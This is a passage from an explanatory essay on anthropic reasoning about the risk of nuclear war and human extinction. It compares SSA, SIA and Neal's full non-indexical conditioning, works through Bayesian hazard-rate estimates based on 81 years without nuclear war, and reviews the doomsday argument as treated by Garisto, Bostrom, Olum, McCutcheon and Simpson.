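The result for nuclear war does not depend on accepting Thomas's rule. Suppose there is only one inhabited world, and it goes through a Cold War. The danger is either high, with a 99% chance that the Cold War ends in extinction, or low, with a 10% chance, and the two are equally probable beforehand. A billion people live before the Cold War and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it.

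You find that you live after the Cold War. Under SSA, the probability of this is the chance of survival multiplied by the share of people who live afterwards, which is one half in any surviving world. The probability of high danger is therefore

$$\frac{0.5\times0.01\times0.5}{0.5\times0.01\times0.5+0.5\times0.90\times0.5}=\frac{1}{91}\approx1.1\%.$$

Survival has reduced the probability of high danger from 50% to 1.1%. Under SIA, that probability is only 35% before you learn when you live, because a dangerous world probably has fewer people in it. Learning that you live after the Cold War lowers it to the same 1.1%.

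The two rules agree because every world that survives has two billion people. If the low-danger world had a much larger future, SSA would shift probability towards the high-danger one. Suppose that another 98 billion people will live in the low-danger world and none in the high-danger world. Your birth rank is then fifty times as probable in the high-danger world, and the probability of high danger rises from 1.1% to 36%. This is still below 50%, but the rise cancels most of the reduction due to survival. The date supplies evidence for both the adjustment for survival and the adjustment for birth rank.

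A practical choice also shows that survival is evidence about the risk. Suppose you must live through a second, equally dangerous Cold War, either in your own world or in one chosen at random from the original two kinds. Your chance of surviving is 89% if you stay and about 45% if you move, so you have a reason to stay. If having survived the first Cold War were no evidence, you would have no reason to prefer either option.

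Adding more worlds brings the shadow back only if your reference class is limited to people who live after a Cold War. Among many Earths that all face the same level of danger, some always survive, so there are always people who look back on a peaceful Cold War. Anyone in that class was certain to see survival, so seeing it is no evidence about the danger. If the class also includes people who lived before the Cold War, the probability of high danger falls to about 2%, because you would be unlikely to find yourself among the later people if only one Earth in a hundred survived.

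Brewer and colleagues quantify a simpler inference of this kind, similar to Bostrom's about Sweden and the United States. In their example, Alice doesn't know whether Wales or the United States has more people. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of their combined population as equally probable, learning that she is Welsh raises the probability that Wales has more people from 50% to 75%. By the same reasoning, being a survivor is some evidence that there are many survivors.

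### Turchin's defence

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the anthropic shadow, mainly as it applies to the climate. He argues that the world may be more fragile than it looks, like an overinflated balloon that a pin could burst. If a natural catastrophe is long overdue and we have escaped it by luck, a small human action could trigger it.

He considers the objection from SIA that an observer is more likely to be in a world where catastrophes are rare, because more observers survive there. His main reply is that perhaps every inhabited planet has some minimum level of danger, since the asteroids that threaten life may also have been necessary for it, for instance by bringing water to Earth.

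Turchin adds that dangerous planets may be so common that most survivors live on them anyway. In his example, life has a 1% chance of surviving on each of 10,000 planets and is sure to survive on ten others. About 100 of the first kind and all ten of the second end up with observers, so a typical observer lives on a dangerous planet where life survived by luck. This is possible, but survival is still evidence of safety, because the chance that a planet is dangerous falls from 99.9% for one chosen at random at the start to 91% for one where life survived. Danger remains probable because Turchin assumed at the outset that safe planets are extremely rare.

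Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall raised another objection in their 2019 study of natural extinction risks. If people have been able to observe their own history for 20,000 years, a high rate of extinction would make it surprising to be alive so late in that period. Turchin answers that hunter-gatherers and medieval writers don't count, because they could not have understood the anthropic shadow. He would count only people who can think about the question, and they have existed for about fifty years.

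Turchin accepts, however, that nuclear war is an exception. Carter proposed the anthropic principle in 1973, so people able to reason this way have lived through most of the nuclear age. If the typical time until a nuclear war were ten years, they would be unlikely to find themselves more than 75 years after the first bombs. Turchin therefore accepts survival as evidence against so short a time. He compares typical times of 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and thinks that our position favours 100. Survival alone would slightly favour 1,000 over 100, since the chance of getting through 75 years is 95% if the typical time is 1,000 years and 59% if it is 100. Turchin still prefers 100 on the basis of a doomsday argument, because we would be surprisingly early if wars came only every thousand years.

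He still thinks survival bias may lead us to underestimate how easily an accident or a provocation could start a nuclear war. He grants that such a war would probably not kill everyone, but says it would destroy many universities and leave fewer scientists to discuss the question. People who do discuss it would therefore mostly live in worlds that had avoided the war.

### Wars that leave survivors

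A war can hide itself from history only to the extent that it removes the people who would have recorded it. To see how large the effect could be, take the case that favours the shadow most, with many Earths and a reference class limited to people alive today. Let $w$ be the probability that an Earth has had a nuclear war by now, and let $a$ be the number of people on an Earth that has had one, as a fraction of the number on an Earth that has not. A randomly chosen person finds no nuclear war in their history with probability

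$$\frac{1-w}{1-w+wa}.$$

The table compares a dangerous world, where $w$ is 60%, with a safer one, where it is 10%. The last column shows how strongly a history without nuclear war favours the safer world.

| Effect of the war | $a$ | No war seen, if $w=60\%$ | No war seen, if $w=10\%$ | Factor favouring the safer world |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No effect on population | 1 | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
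| One billion of eight billion die | 0.875 | 43% | 91% | 2.1 |
| Five billion of eight billion die | 0.375 | 64% | 96% | 1.5 |
| Nine-tenths of the relevant people are lost | 0.1 | 87% | 99% | 1.14 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A loss of one billion people is within the range of estimates for a war between India and Pakistan, and a loss of five billion matches the worst case for a full-scale war between Russia and the United States. In both cases, most, or at least some, of the evidence from peace survives, even on assumptions that favour the shadow. The table ignores any recovery or further decline after the war. The fourth row corresponds to a guess in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* that a war that killed a billion people would leave a tenth as many people interested in these arguments. Anyone who uses that row has to explain why the other survivors, who would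 certainly know about the war, should not count.

A participant in the same discussion argues that if the world had been through many near misses, there should be many possible histories in which bombs destroyed much of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere lived on. Observers who survived by luck should often find themselves in such a damaged world. How often depends on how many people would be left, but we don't find even a small nuclear war in our past. A small war would have left nearly everyone alive to remember it, so survivorship bias barely affects the evidence from its absence.

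Another participant argues that the peace since 1945 should reassure New Zealanders more than the owners of a family shop in Washington, who would probably not exist if there had been a nuclear war. The argument about Jack and Jill shows why this is wrong. The shop owners and the New Zealanders can read the same history books, and neither group knows anything about the risk of war that the other doesn't.

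### How much 81 years can show

Survival should lower our estimate of the risk, but how far depends on how firm that estimate was. Suppose the hazard rate at time $s$ is $\theta\,r(s)$, where $\theta$ is the unknown hazard rate today and $r(s)$ is the known danger at time $s$ relative to today. If the relative dangers of all the years so far add up to $R$, the probability of no war in that time is $e^{-\theta R}$.

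A convenient prior for an unknown rate is the *gamma distribution*, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape $\alpha$ and a rate $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/\beta$. Multiplying it by the probability of survival gives

$$p(\theta\mid\text{no war})\propto\theta^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\theta}\times e^{-R\theta}=\theta^{\alpha-1}e^{-(\beta+R)\theta}.$$

This is another gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate of $\beta+R$, so the new estimate is $\alpha/(\beta+R)$.

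A prior with shape 1 and rate 100 has a mean of 1% a year and leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is above 3%. If every year since 1945 was equally dangerous, $R$ is 81 and the estimate falls to $1/181$, or 0.55%. A prior with shape 100 and rate 10,000 also has a mean of 1%, but someone who holds it is almost certain of that figure, and their estimate falls only to 0.99%. So a person whose estimate hardly changes after 81 years without nuclear war need not believe in an anthropic shadow. They may just have been very sure to begin with, though it is hard to see what could justify such confidence about nuclear war.

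The years since 1945 were not equally dangerous. In the earlier example with two hazard rates, the danger from 1945 to 1962 was four times as great as it has been since. With the broader prior for today's rate, $R$ is $4\times17+64$, or 132, and the estimate falls to $1/232$, or 0.43%. Surviving the early years is stronger evidence of low risk than surviving the same number of calmer ones, provided that the risk in both periods depends on the same unknown level $\theta$.

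But the danger in the two periods may have had unrelated causes. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the hazard rates before and after the end of 1962, with independent priors. Then

$$p(\theta_1,\theta_2\mid\text{no war})\propto p(\theta_1)e^{-17\theta_1}\times p(\theta_2)e^{-64\theta_2}.$$

The expression splits into one factor for each period. Surviving the first period is no evidence about the risk in the second, however dangerous the first was, so only the 64 years since 1962 count towards today's estimate. If another unrelated period began in 2026, the estimate would go back to 1%.

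| Assumption | Years of evidence, weighted by danger | Estimated rate today | Chance of war in the next century |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All years equally dangerous | 81 | 0.55% | 36% |
| Early years four times as dangerous, with the same underlying level | 132 | 0.43% | 30% |
| Two periods with unrelated causes | 64 | 0.61% | 38% |
| A new and unrelated period begins in 2026 | 0 | 1% | 50% |

The last column averages over the remaining uncertainty about the rate and assumes that the rate stays constant from now on.

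The truth probably lies between a shared level and complete independence. The United States and Russia still keep missiles on high alert, so decades of false alarms without a launch are some evidence about the next false alarm. But the peaceful end of the Berlin crisis is little evidence about India and Pakistan. The expiry of New START and the growth of China's arsenal also make the years since 1962 a less reliable guide to the coming ones. Estimating the risk therefore requires judging which of the past 81 years resemble the future, as well as knowing that it is 2026.

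With a shared level, the estimate also depends on when one makes it. Someone who used the same prior and knew the relative dangers would have put the rate for the calmer years at 0.60% at the end of 1962, 0.51% in 1990 and 0.43% in 2026. The hazard rate in this example was constant throughout that time, so the estimate fell only because the evidence grew.

Survival over the same 81 years is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 0.007% a year. If that is the mean of a prior with shape 1, survival since 1945 reduces it by only about half a percent of its value, because humanity would probably have survived so short a period under almost any plausible risk of extinction. A lower estimate for nuclear war would also lower the estimate for extinction, but only if the chance of a war killing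 everyone is assumed to stay the same.

### Near misses

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but there have been many incidents in which one could have begun, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) treats them as evidence of danger and luck. It says that Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on the Soviet submarine that nearly armed its nuclear torpedo in 1962, may have stopped a nuclear attack by himself.

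In a 2021 conversation with Ord, which *nuclear war anthropics* quotes, the podcast host Julia Galef said she would have given many such incidents about a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. But with so many incidents, the absence of a war then looks very surprising, which made her doubt her estimates. Ord agreed that estimates adding up to a very large total suggest a mistake. Ten independent incidents with a 25% chance each would have left the world only a 6% chance of avoiding war.

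One participant in the discussion asks why neither of them mentioned the anthropic shadow, since it would make risk estimates look reasonable to survivors individually but too high in total. Another replies that before concluding we were very lucky, we should look for a more probable explanation, such as estimates that are too high. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the chance of war in each of the ten incidents was either 25% or 2%, with both equally probable beforehand. After ten incidents without a war, the probability that it was 25% falls from 50% to about 6%.

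The more likely incidents are to be deadly, the fewer near misses survivors should find, which counts against Turchin's suggestion that frequent near misses may be a sign of an anthropic shadow. If incidents occur at random and each has an even chance of leaving no survivors, the surviving worlds will have had, on average, half as many incidents as one would expect from the underlying rate. A long list of harmless incidents therefore suggests that incidents are common, that each is less dangerous than it looks, or both.

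The yearly hazard rate is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the chance $c$ that an incident leads to war. Each new near miss raises the first number and lowers our estimate of the second. Suppose we start with no idea of $c$ and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After $k$ incidents without a war, the average estimate of $c$ is $1/(k+2)$. Over 81 years, the estimated hazard rate is

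$$\frac{k}{81}\times\frac{1}{k+2}.$$

This gives 0.41% a year for one incident, 1.03% for ten, and 1.19% for sixty, the number Baum and colleagues collected. The first few near misses raise the estimate a great deal, and the next fifty hardly change it. For someone certain that every incident had a 25% chance of leading to war, each additional incident would instead add about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly rate, and ten would bring it to 3.1%.

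The historical record doesn't show which of them is closer to the truth. Sixty incidents as different as a crashed bomber and a confrontation at sea don't share a single value of $c$. The danger may have fallen with every near miss if governments repaired the fault behind each false alarm. But getting through these incidents without nuclear war could also have made the next crisis more dangerous, if officers learned to ignore warnings and leaders learned to expect the other side to back down.

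## How the observer is assumed to be selected

In the earlier example of a dangerous or fairly safe Cold War, SSA raised the probability of high danger from 1.1% to 36% when the safer world had another 98 billion future people. Those people would not change the crises, the weapons or anything the survivors remember. They matter only to someone who reasons as if randomly selected from everyone who will ever live, and their effect depends on how that selection is assumed to work.

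### Prisoners, urns and a warden

Garisto describes a prison with two cellblocks, one with 2 cells and one with 6. Each cell holds one prisoner. You are one of the eight, and you see from your door that you are in cell number 2. Each block has one cell with that number, so the probability that you are in the small block is 1/2.

Suppose there are two urns instead of the blocks, one holding balls numbered 1 and 2 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 6. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball from it and get number 2. The chance of drawing that ball was 1/2 from the small urn and 1/6 from the large one, so the odds are 3 to 1 that you picked the small urn, a probability of 3/4.

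The answers differ because you first chose between two urns with equal chances, although one held three times as many balls, and then chose a ball. Nobody chose a cellblock for the prisoner, so before looking at the door, the prisoner had only a 2 in 8 chance of being in the small block. Seeing the number 2 raises this chance to 1/2. Garisto calls the urn case a "Pick" and the prisoner's case a "Be".

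The same reasoning applies to prisoners as to balls. Suppose a prison has a block of two cells and a block of six, with one prisoner in each cell and the cells in each block numbered from 1. If a warden picks a block at random, then a prisoner from that block, and the prisoner's cell is numbered 2, she should put the probability of the small block at 3/4. If she instead picks one of the eight prisoners at random while they are all eating in the cafeteria, the probability is 1/2. If the large block had 2,000 cells, a prisoner in cell 2 should still say 1/2, but a warden who picked a block first should say 99.9%.

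The prisoner's reasoning uses only SSA, yet it weights each block by its number of occupants, as SIA does. Garisto therefore calls SIA a "kludge", a factor added by hand that SSA already supplies where it is needed. He argues that SIA gives the wrong answer for a prisoner whom the warden has picked, 1/2 instead of 3/4. This criticism is unfair to SIA, because being picked is further evidence. The warden's chance of picking any given prisoner was one in four in the small block and one in twelve in the large one, so someone who accepts SIA can multiply even odds by three and also arrive at 3/4.

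### Worlds that coexist and worlds that compete

The two rules disagree when there is only one cellblock and you don't know whether it has 2 cells or 6.

| Situation of the prisoner in cell 2 | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both blocks exist | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both exist, and a warden picks a block and then you | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only one block exists, and either size was equally likely | 3/4 | 1/2 |

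Garisto treats the last case as a Pick, since only one of the two hypotheses about the block is true. He calls a selection *inclusive* if everything one considers possible exists somewhere, and *exclusive* if some of it doesn't. The doomsday shift requires an exclusive selection, so one of his four conditions is that the world has a single true lifetime.

The answer therefore depends on some remote facts. The selection is inclusive if quantum theory describes many branching worlds, with Schrödinger's cat alive in one branch and dead in another, and exclusive if only one outcome is real. The same crisis between nuclear powers would then support a doomsday shift on one interpretation of quantum mechanics and not on the other, even though the missiles would behave the same way on both. Olum takes this as a reason to reject SSA without SIA. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday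 Argument* that beliefs about distant observers can affect how confident we should be about an event here without changing its chance.

### How the shift cancels

Bostrom himself works through an inclusive case. Suppose we know that a million civilisations will each have had 200 billion members and another million will each have had 200 trillion. Humanity is one of these civilisations, but we don't know which kind.

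1. Estimate the probability that humanity is small from the known dangers alone. With the earlier figure of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19.
2. Take into account that you are human. Most observers belong to large civilisations, so a random observer is a thousand times more likely to be a member of our species if it is large. The odds of a small total fall to 1 to 19,000.
3. Take into account that you are among the first 200 billion of your species. This is certain if humanity is small and has a chance of one in a thousand if it is large. The odds return to 1 to 19.

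The result is 5% again, so someone who knew about the aliens but applied SSA only to humans would get the wrong answer. Bostrom calls the aliens *outsiders*, observers in the reference class whom the calculation leaves out. He credits the point to Dieks (1992). Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page demonstrated it in 1994, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found it independently in 1999.

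In this example SSA is enough, because the other civilisations exist. SIA extends the cancellation to a universe that contains only us. If hypothesis $a$ implies a total of $N_a$ observers and has an ordinary probability of $P(a)$, then, as Olum writes it, the probability after taking a birth rank $R$ into account is

$$P(a\mid R)\propto\frac{1}{N_a}\times N_a\times P(a)=P(a),$$

provided that $N_a$ is at least $R$. The first factor is the doomsday shift, and the second is the greater chance of existing at all if there are more people.

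The cancellation also removes the need to forget the date. Under SSA with SIA, the probability of a history is proportional to its prior multiplied by the number of people in it who have exactly your evidence. Suppose you know that it is 2026 and that there are about 12,000 nuclear warheads. A history that ends in 2100 and one that continues for a million years can contain the same number of people who know this, so the date is not evidence for either, and an analyst's forecast made in 2026 needs no correction. Only people who use SSA without SIA need a risk estimate from someone who doesn't know the year.

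Olum takes a similar view of the dangers themselves. He thinks it hardly matters how many people lived before humanity got the means to destroy itself. He writes that "The danger is at the present time", when we have those means but not good safeguards.

### The case for counting possible people

Olum supports SIA with two versions of his coin-toss experiment, which uses ten rooms on heads and a thousand on tails. Both versions have a large pool of volunteers. In the random version, the experimenter draws all the participants by lot. Taking part is therefore evidence for tails, and learning that your room number is ten or below brings you back to even odds, as with SIA. In the guaranteed version, the experimenter always includes you. Taking part is then no evidence for either outcome, so learning that your room number is ten or below makes you 99% sure of heads, as with SSA alone.

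People can agree about both experiments and still dispute which one resembles being born. Olum chooses the random version because everyone in it can reason the same way. The experimenter can't have guaranteed a place to all thousand people who take part if the coin lands tails, because there would not have been room for them all if it had landed heads. To apply the guaranteed version to birth, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist but that most future people are not.

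Bostrom rejects this comparison. He imagines a messenger who picks a random *possible* person, checks whether that person exists, and reports back. A report that the person exists would be evidence of a large population. But nobody has ever learned from such a report that they themselves do not exist. He argues that we are samples from the people who actually exist, so our existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers like us.

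Olum has a good reply. Suppose there are ten billion people if a coin lands tails and a known number $n$ if it lands heads. Without SIA, the probability of heads is 1/2 for any positive $n$, however small, but drops to zero when $n$ is zero. With SIA, it falls smoothly to zero as $n$ does.

SSA without SIA also appears to give people strange powers. In another of Olum's examples, a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, our early birth rank reduces the probability of a supernova from 90% to less than 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet reached us. Bostrom has argued that this is less bad than it sounds because nobody is causing the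 star to do anything, but Olum finds it simpler to reject the reasoning that leads to it.

The two rules give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which does not involve extinction. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier awakening. When she wakes, SSA alone would usually give heads a probability of 1/2, while adding SIA gives 1/3. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, including one in which Beauty is offered a bet at each awakening that wins two dollars on tails and loses three on heads. Someone who believes in 1/2 seems bound to refuse it. But accepting every time wins four dollars on tails and loses three on heads, an average gain of fifty cents per experiment. Garisto answers that a believer in 1/2 can calculate this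 too, since she knows she will bet twice if the coin lands tails. He thinks both answers are right and differ only in what Beauty counts as herself.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The main objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates that they consider equally plausible. On one theory the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more probable.

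Neal points out that the philosopher would not change her mind even if the experiment contradicted her, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck is surely greater than one in a trillion. If one theory implied infinitely many observers and had any nonzero prior probability, SIA would make her certain of it. Bostrom argues that the doomsday shift can't cancel this effect, because we know our rank among humans but not among all observers in the universe.

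Olum accepts most of what the philosopher believes. If the universe had large and small regions, a random observer would almost certainly be in a large one, and Olum sees no reason to treat rival theories differently. But he allows that theories may deserve a lower prior the more observers they imply. Otherwise a crank could propose that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies on "other planes", and the number of observers would outweigh any amount of scientific opinion against the theory. However, giving larger human populations a lower prior too, in inverse proportion to their size, would bring back the doomsday shift, so Olum has to apply the penalty to theories about the universe and not to forecasts about humanity.

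*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* adds that the penalty may not be large enough. If the expected number of observers is infinite under one's prior, SIA still assigns probability 1 to there being more observers than any given finite number. The same paper examines Bradley Monton's 2003 suggestion that one could run a doomsday argument without a birth rank, by finding a property that the same number of people would have on either theory. One can construct such a property only by ignoring part of what one knows about oneself, and on the theory with more observers, almost nobody's full description would include it.

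Garisto agrees that the philosopher is presumptuous, because only one of the theories she is choosing between is true. If each theory were true in a different part of the universe and she asked which part she was in, he would agree with her. This fits his distinction, but it doesn't explain why possible people should be ignored when nobody knows which theory is true.

Neal separates two versions of the story. In one, the theories give the universe the same size but different densities of observers. He tests this version with *companions*, imaginary observers of another kind, each of whom has the same information as the person they are paired with. Suppose there are 100 companions in either case, and either 10 or 100 people. Every person has a companion, so under SSA applied only to people, a person who meets their companion learns nothing about how many people there are. The companion was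 certain to be paired if there were 100 people but had only a one in ten chance if there were 10, and so favours 100 by ten to one. Two reasoners with the same information should not disagree in this way. With SIA, the person also favours 100 by ten to one. Without SIA, they can agree on odds of 5.5 to 1, but only if both use a reference class that includes people and companions.

Neal concludes that the philosopher is probably right in this version. In the version where the theories differ about the size of the universe, he thinks the assumptions are too fantastic for our intuitions to guide us. The comparison with density is also inexact for humanity's future, because future people are separated from us by time. The objection is therefore weaker against SIA when it is applied to extinction than when it is applied to cosmology, though anyone who adopts SIA as a general rule has to defend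 both applications.

### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal would prefer to do without both SSA and SIA. His alternative is *full non-indexical conditioning*, which means updating on the fact that *someone* in the universe has all of one's memories, in every detail. "Non-indexical" means that the evidence is stated without words such as "I" and "now".

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, each number equally probable at the start. You take part, toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that some participant got this result, the probability of 20 participants would be 6.9%, and of one, 0.9%. But you also know that this participant has your age, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that a given person matches you in every respect is tiny, so the chance that someone does is almost exactly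 proportional to the number of participants. The probabilities become 9.5% for 20 people and 0.5% for one, the same as if you had taken into account your chance of being recruited. Neal thus gets the same results as SSA combined with SIA, but without needing a reference class.

Earlier, Brewer and colleagues multiplied $\epsilon$, the chance that Alice exists with all her properties, by $1/N$ for drawing her from all $N$ humans. Neal's method uses $\epsilon$ alone. If Alice remembers 2026, people born in 3026 have no effect on whether someone with her memories exists, so a longer future is as probable as an ordinary forecast would make it. In the Cold War example, the method gives a 1.1% probability of high danger, however many people come later.

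It also uses the date throughout. Alice's memories include the year and the arsenals, and any link between building bombs early and dying out early counts as ordinary evidence. The hard part is estimating $\epsilon$ for each possible history. In practice, one would set aside the personal details, which have no bearing on extinction, and use what one knows about nuclear weapons to make much the same estimate as an analyst who had never heard of the doomsday argument.

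Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, objects to inferring a large population from the rarity of one's own memories or DNA. Suppose all you know about the British lottery is that six particular numbers once came up. That would suggest there had been many draws if you had chosen the numbers in advance, but not if someone read them out from a past draw. Simpson thinks our personal details are like the numbers read out afterwards. This is Bostrom's point about the messenger again. It shows that full non-indexical conditioning does not settle the dispute over SIA, because people can still disagree about whether "someone has these memories" is the right description of the evidence.

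Neal also acknowledges that the method can't favour one theory over another if the universe is large enough, because someone with your exact memories would then exist whichever theory was true. He therefore confines the argument at first to universes too small for such duplicates to be likely, and considers infinite ones separately.

### Uncertainty about the chance of doom

Randall McCutcheon wrote *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* to show that Carter's reasoning doesn't need the urns. In McCutcheon's reading, Carter applied observer selection only to rival theories, which are true everywhere or nowhere, and not to chance events, which turn out differently in different places. For example, the claim that a coin is biased is a theory, and seeing the coin land heads, a chance event, can support it.

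Let $x$ be the share of human-like species that die out early, with a total of 200 billion members, while the rest reach 200 trillion. Different values of $x$ are rival theories. If $x$ is correct, the fraction of all people in such species who are among the first 200 billion of their kind is

$$\frac{x+(1-x)}{x+1000(1-x)}=\frac{1}{1000-999x}.$$

Someone with an early birth rank multiplies the prior for each $x$ by this factor. The probability that our species dies early is then the new average of $x$. If the prior average is 50%, this produces the four earlier figures, from 66% to 97%, and the two extreme cases on either side of them.

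| Prior beliefs about the share $x$ | Probability of early doom afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Certain to be exactly one half | 50% |
| Concentrated around one half, $6x(1-x)$ | 66% |
| Every share equally probable | 86% |
| Zero at one half, rising towards both extremes | 95% |
| Lowest at one half, rising more steeply, $1/\bigl(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}\bigr)$ | 97% |
| Either no species dies early or all do | 99.9% |

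The usual presentation corresponds to the last row. McCutcheon guesses that Carter would have favoured priors like those in the two rows above it, because in a similar problem about evolution Carter set aside the intermediate case as less plausible. Garisto derives a general formula for a prison drawn at random from many, with every mix of small and large blocks equally probable. When large blocks are a thousand times the size of small ones, the formula also gives 86%.

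The first row agrees with Thomas's rule that known chances should guide us. Even Leslie conceded something close to this rule, in an example that McCutcheon quotes. In it, you are in a small room, and God was going to fill a much larger room unless two dice landed double six. Leslie said that if you know the dice are fair and their fall is truly random, being in the small room gives you no reason to change your estimate of one in thirty-six for a double six. If you suspect the dice are loaded, it does give you a reason. Leslie thought the randomness mattered, whereas McCutcheon thinks only the uncertainty about the loading does.

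The effect can be much smaller if one starts from Bostrom's 5% instead of 50%. If the share of species that die early is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%, the calculation raises the average only from 5% to 5.1%. If there is a 96% chance that one species in a hundred dies early and a 4% chance that ninety-nine in a hundred do, the average again starts near 5% but rises to 78%. If there is a 5% chance that every species dies early and a 95% chance that none does, it rises to the familiar 98%. A large shift therefore requires taking seriously the possibility that nearly all species like ours die early.

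SIA cancels this version too. It multiplies the prior for each $x$ by the average population of a species, which is proportional to $1000-999x$, and the two factors cancel out. McCutcheon follows Carter in rejecting this weighting for theories, mainly because of the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment.

### Dangers common to all species

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin reach a similar conclusion from physics in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They argue that, under the theory of inflation, space is infinite and contains infinitely many regions like ours. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of histories in each region, so every possible history occurs infinitely often. Civilisations exactly like ours up to today therefore exist with every possible future. Because these civilisations all exist, Bostrom's three steps apply, and our birth rank is no evidence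 that ours will be short-lived.

It can still be evidence about how common such bad luck is. If most civilisations lasted long and filled their galaxies, nearly everyone would live late in a large one. We don't, which suggests that long-lived civilisations are rare everywhere. Knobe and colleagues call this the *universal doomsday* argument. They update the frequency of short-lived civilisations with the same formula that Bostrom used for the total number of humans, and find that the updated frequency is close to 1 unless the initial one was extremely low. That formula is exact only if civilisations are all short-lived or all long-lived. If there is a mix of the two, McCutcheon's calculation is the right one, and its result can be much less pessimistic.

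Their example is an asteroid. Whether a particular rock is on course for Earth is an accident of our solar system, so we should use the astronomers' ordinary estimate. But the number of asteroids in a typical solar system could follow from how planets form. The argument makes it more probable that this number is higher than we think, which would put civilisations everywhere in danger. So they would worry more about undetected asteroids in general than about the orbit of each one.

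Nuclear war involves both dangers that any civilization would face and dangers specific to Earth. Fission works the same way everywhere, and any species that discovers it could probably build a bomb. Perhaps deterrence between rival groups nearly always fails eventually, or firestorms darken the sky on most inhabited planets, and those dangers would be universal. The number of nuclear-armed states, the expiry of New START and the temper of an officer on a Soviet submarine are accidents of our own history, and the argument gives no reason to think them more dangerous than they appear.

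The universal part comes much closer to satisfying the separation assumption. The share of species that destroy themselves within a few centuries of discovering fission is the same in 1900 as in 2026, so learning it would not reveal the year. But nobody has observed another species with nuclear weapons, so the prior for that share is close to guesswork, and an estimate based on today's arsenals can't replace it.

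Garisto argues that universal doomsday cannot occur without the ordinary doomsday shift. In his formalism, as in McCutcheon's table, the updated average share of short-lived worlds equals the updated probability that one's own world is short-lived. So if our birth rank is no evidence about our own fate, it is no evidence about anyone else's. The mathematics is right, but it counts against only part of what Knobe and colleagues claim. They deny that the argument singles out our civilisation, but they add that whatever we learn about civilisations in general also applies to us. Garisto's stronger point is that both quantities shift only if there are rival theories of which just one is true. If the universe contained regions governed by every possible value of the share, birth rank would not be evidence for any of those values.

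Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would also cancel universal doomsday. Olum had defended SIA in his earlier paper, but here he and his co-authors set that controversy aside and work out what follows without assuming SIA.

### A forecast of 0.2% a year

Simpson uses the reasoning about many civilisations to estimate that the risk of human extinction is about 0.2% a year and that the chance humanity won't survive this century is 13%. In his conclusion he says the annual risk is more than 0.2%, although a constant annual risk that gives 13% over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 is nearer 0.17%. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

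He assumes that the populations of civilisations follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which large groups become steadily rarer according to a power law, as with cities. He doesn't know the smallest possible size of a civilisation, so he gives each size a prior in proportion to one over that size. After averaging over the possible distributions, the probability density for a total of $N$ people, given a birth rank of $r$, is

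$$p(N\mid r)=\frac{r}{N^2}\qquad\text{for } N\ge r.$$

This has the same form as Gott's rule, with births in place of years. Simpson takes $r$ to be about 100 billion, allows it to be wrong by a factor of three, and assumes 140 million births a year from now on. The median forecast is that humanity has about 700 years left.

Simpson claims that the result is the same with or without SIA. He argues that a universe with many observers could have a few enormous civilisations or many small ones, so a preference for more observers is no reason to expect ours to be large. The calculation supports this only because it treats the total number of observers as independent of the size of a typical civilisation. Under that assumption, if civilisations last a thousand times longer, there must be a thousand times fewer of them.

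This assumption is hard to justify. The number of planets on which intelligence evolves depends on stars, chemistry and biology, not on whether some species avoids a nuclear war ten billion years later. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, longer survival means more observers in total. SIA then cancels the bias towards small civilisations, and the density becomes proportional to $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$. Without an upper limit, such a distribution puts practically all of its probability on enormous populations, and the forecast of 0.2% no longer follows.

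Even for someone who rejects SIA, the figure has the same weakness as Gott's rule. It depends only on numbers of births, so the invention of the atomic bomb would not have changed it.

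## Whether people of the nuclear age are typical observers

Under SSA, we should reason as if we were random humans, but people alive today are unusual. More than nine-tenths of everyone born so far was born before 1950, and almost none of those people had any way to end human history. If humanity survives for millions of years, people who live later may also see the period when nuclear war threatened humanity as unusual. Critics of the doomsday argument therefore question whether we are justified in treating our place in history as a random draw.

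### Counting balls until the boss returns

George Sowers argued in 2002 that a birth rank can't be a random draw because it depends on when one lives. In a random draw, he wrote, every result must be equally probable no matter when someone takes the sample. But nobody born this year could have had a rank of 10 billion or 10 trillion.

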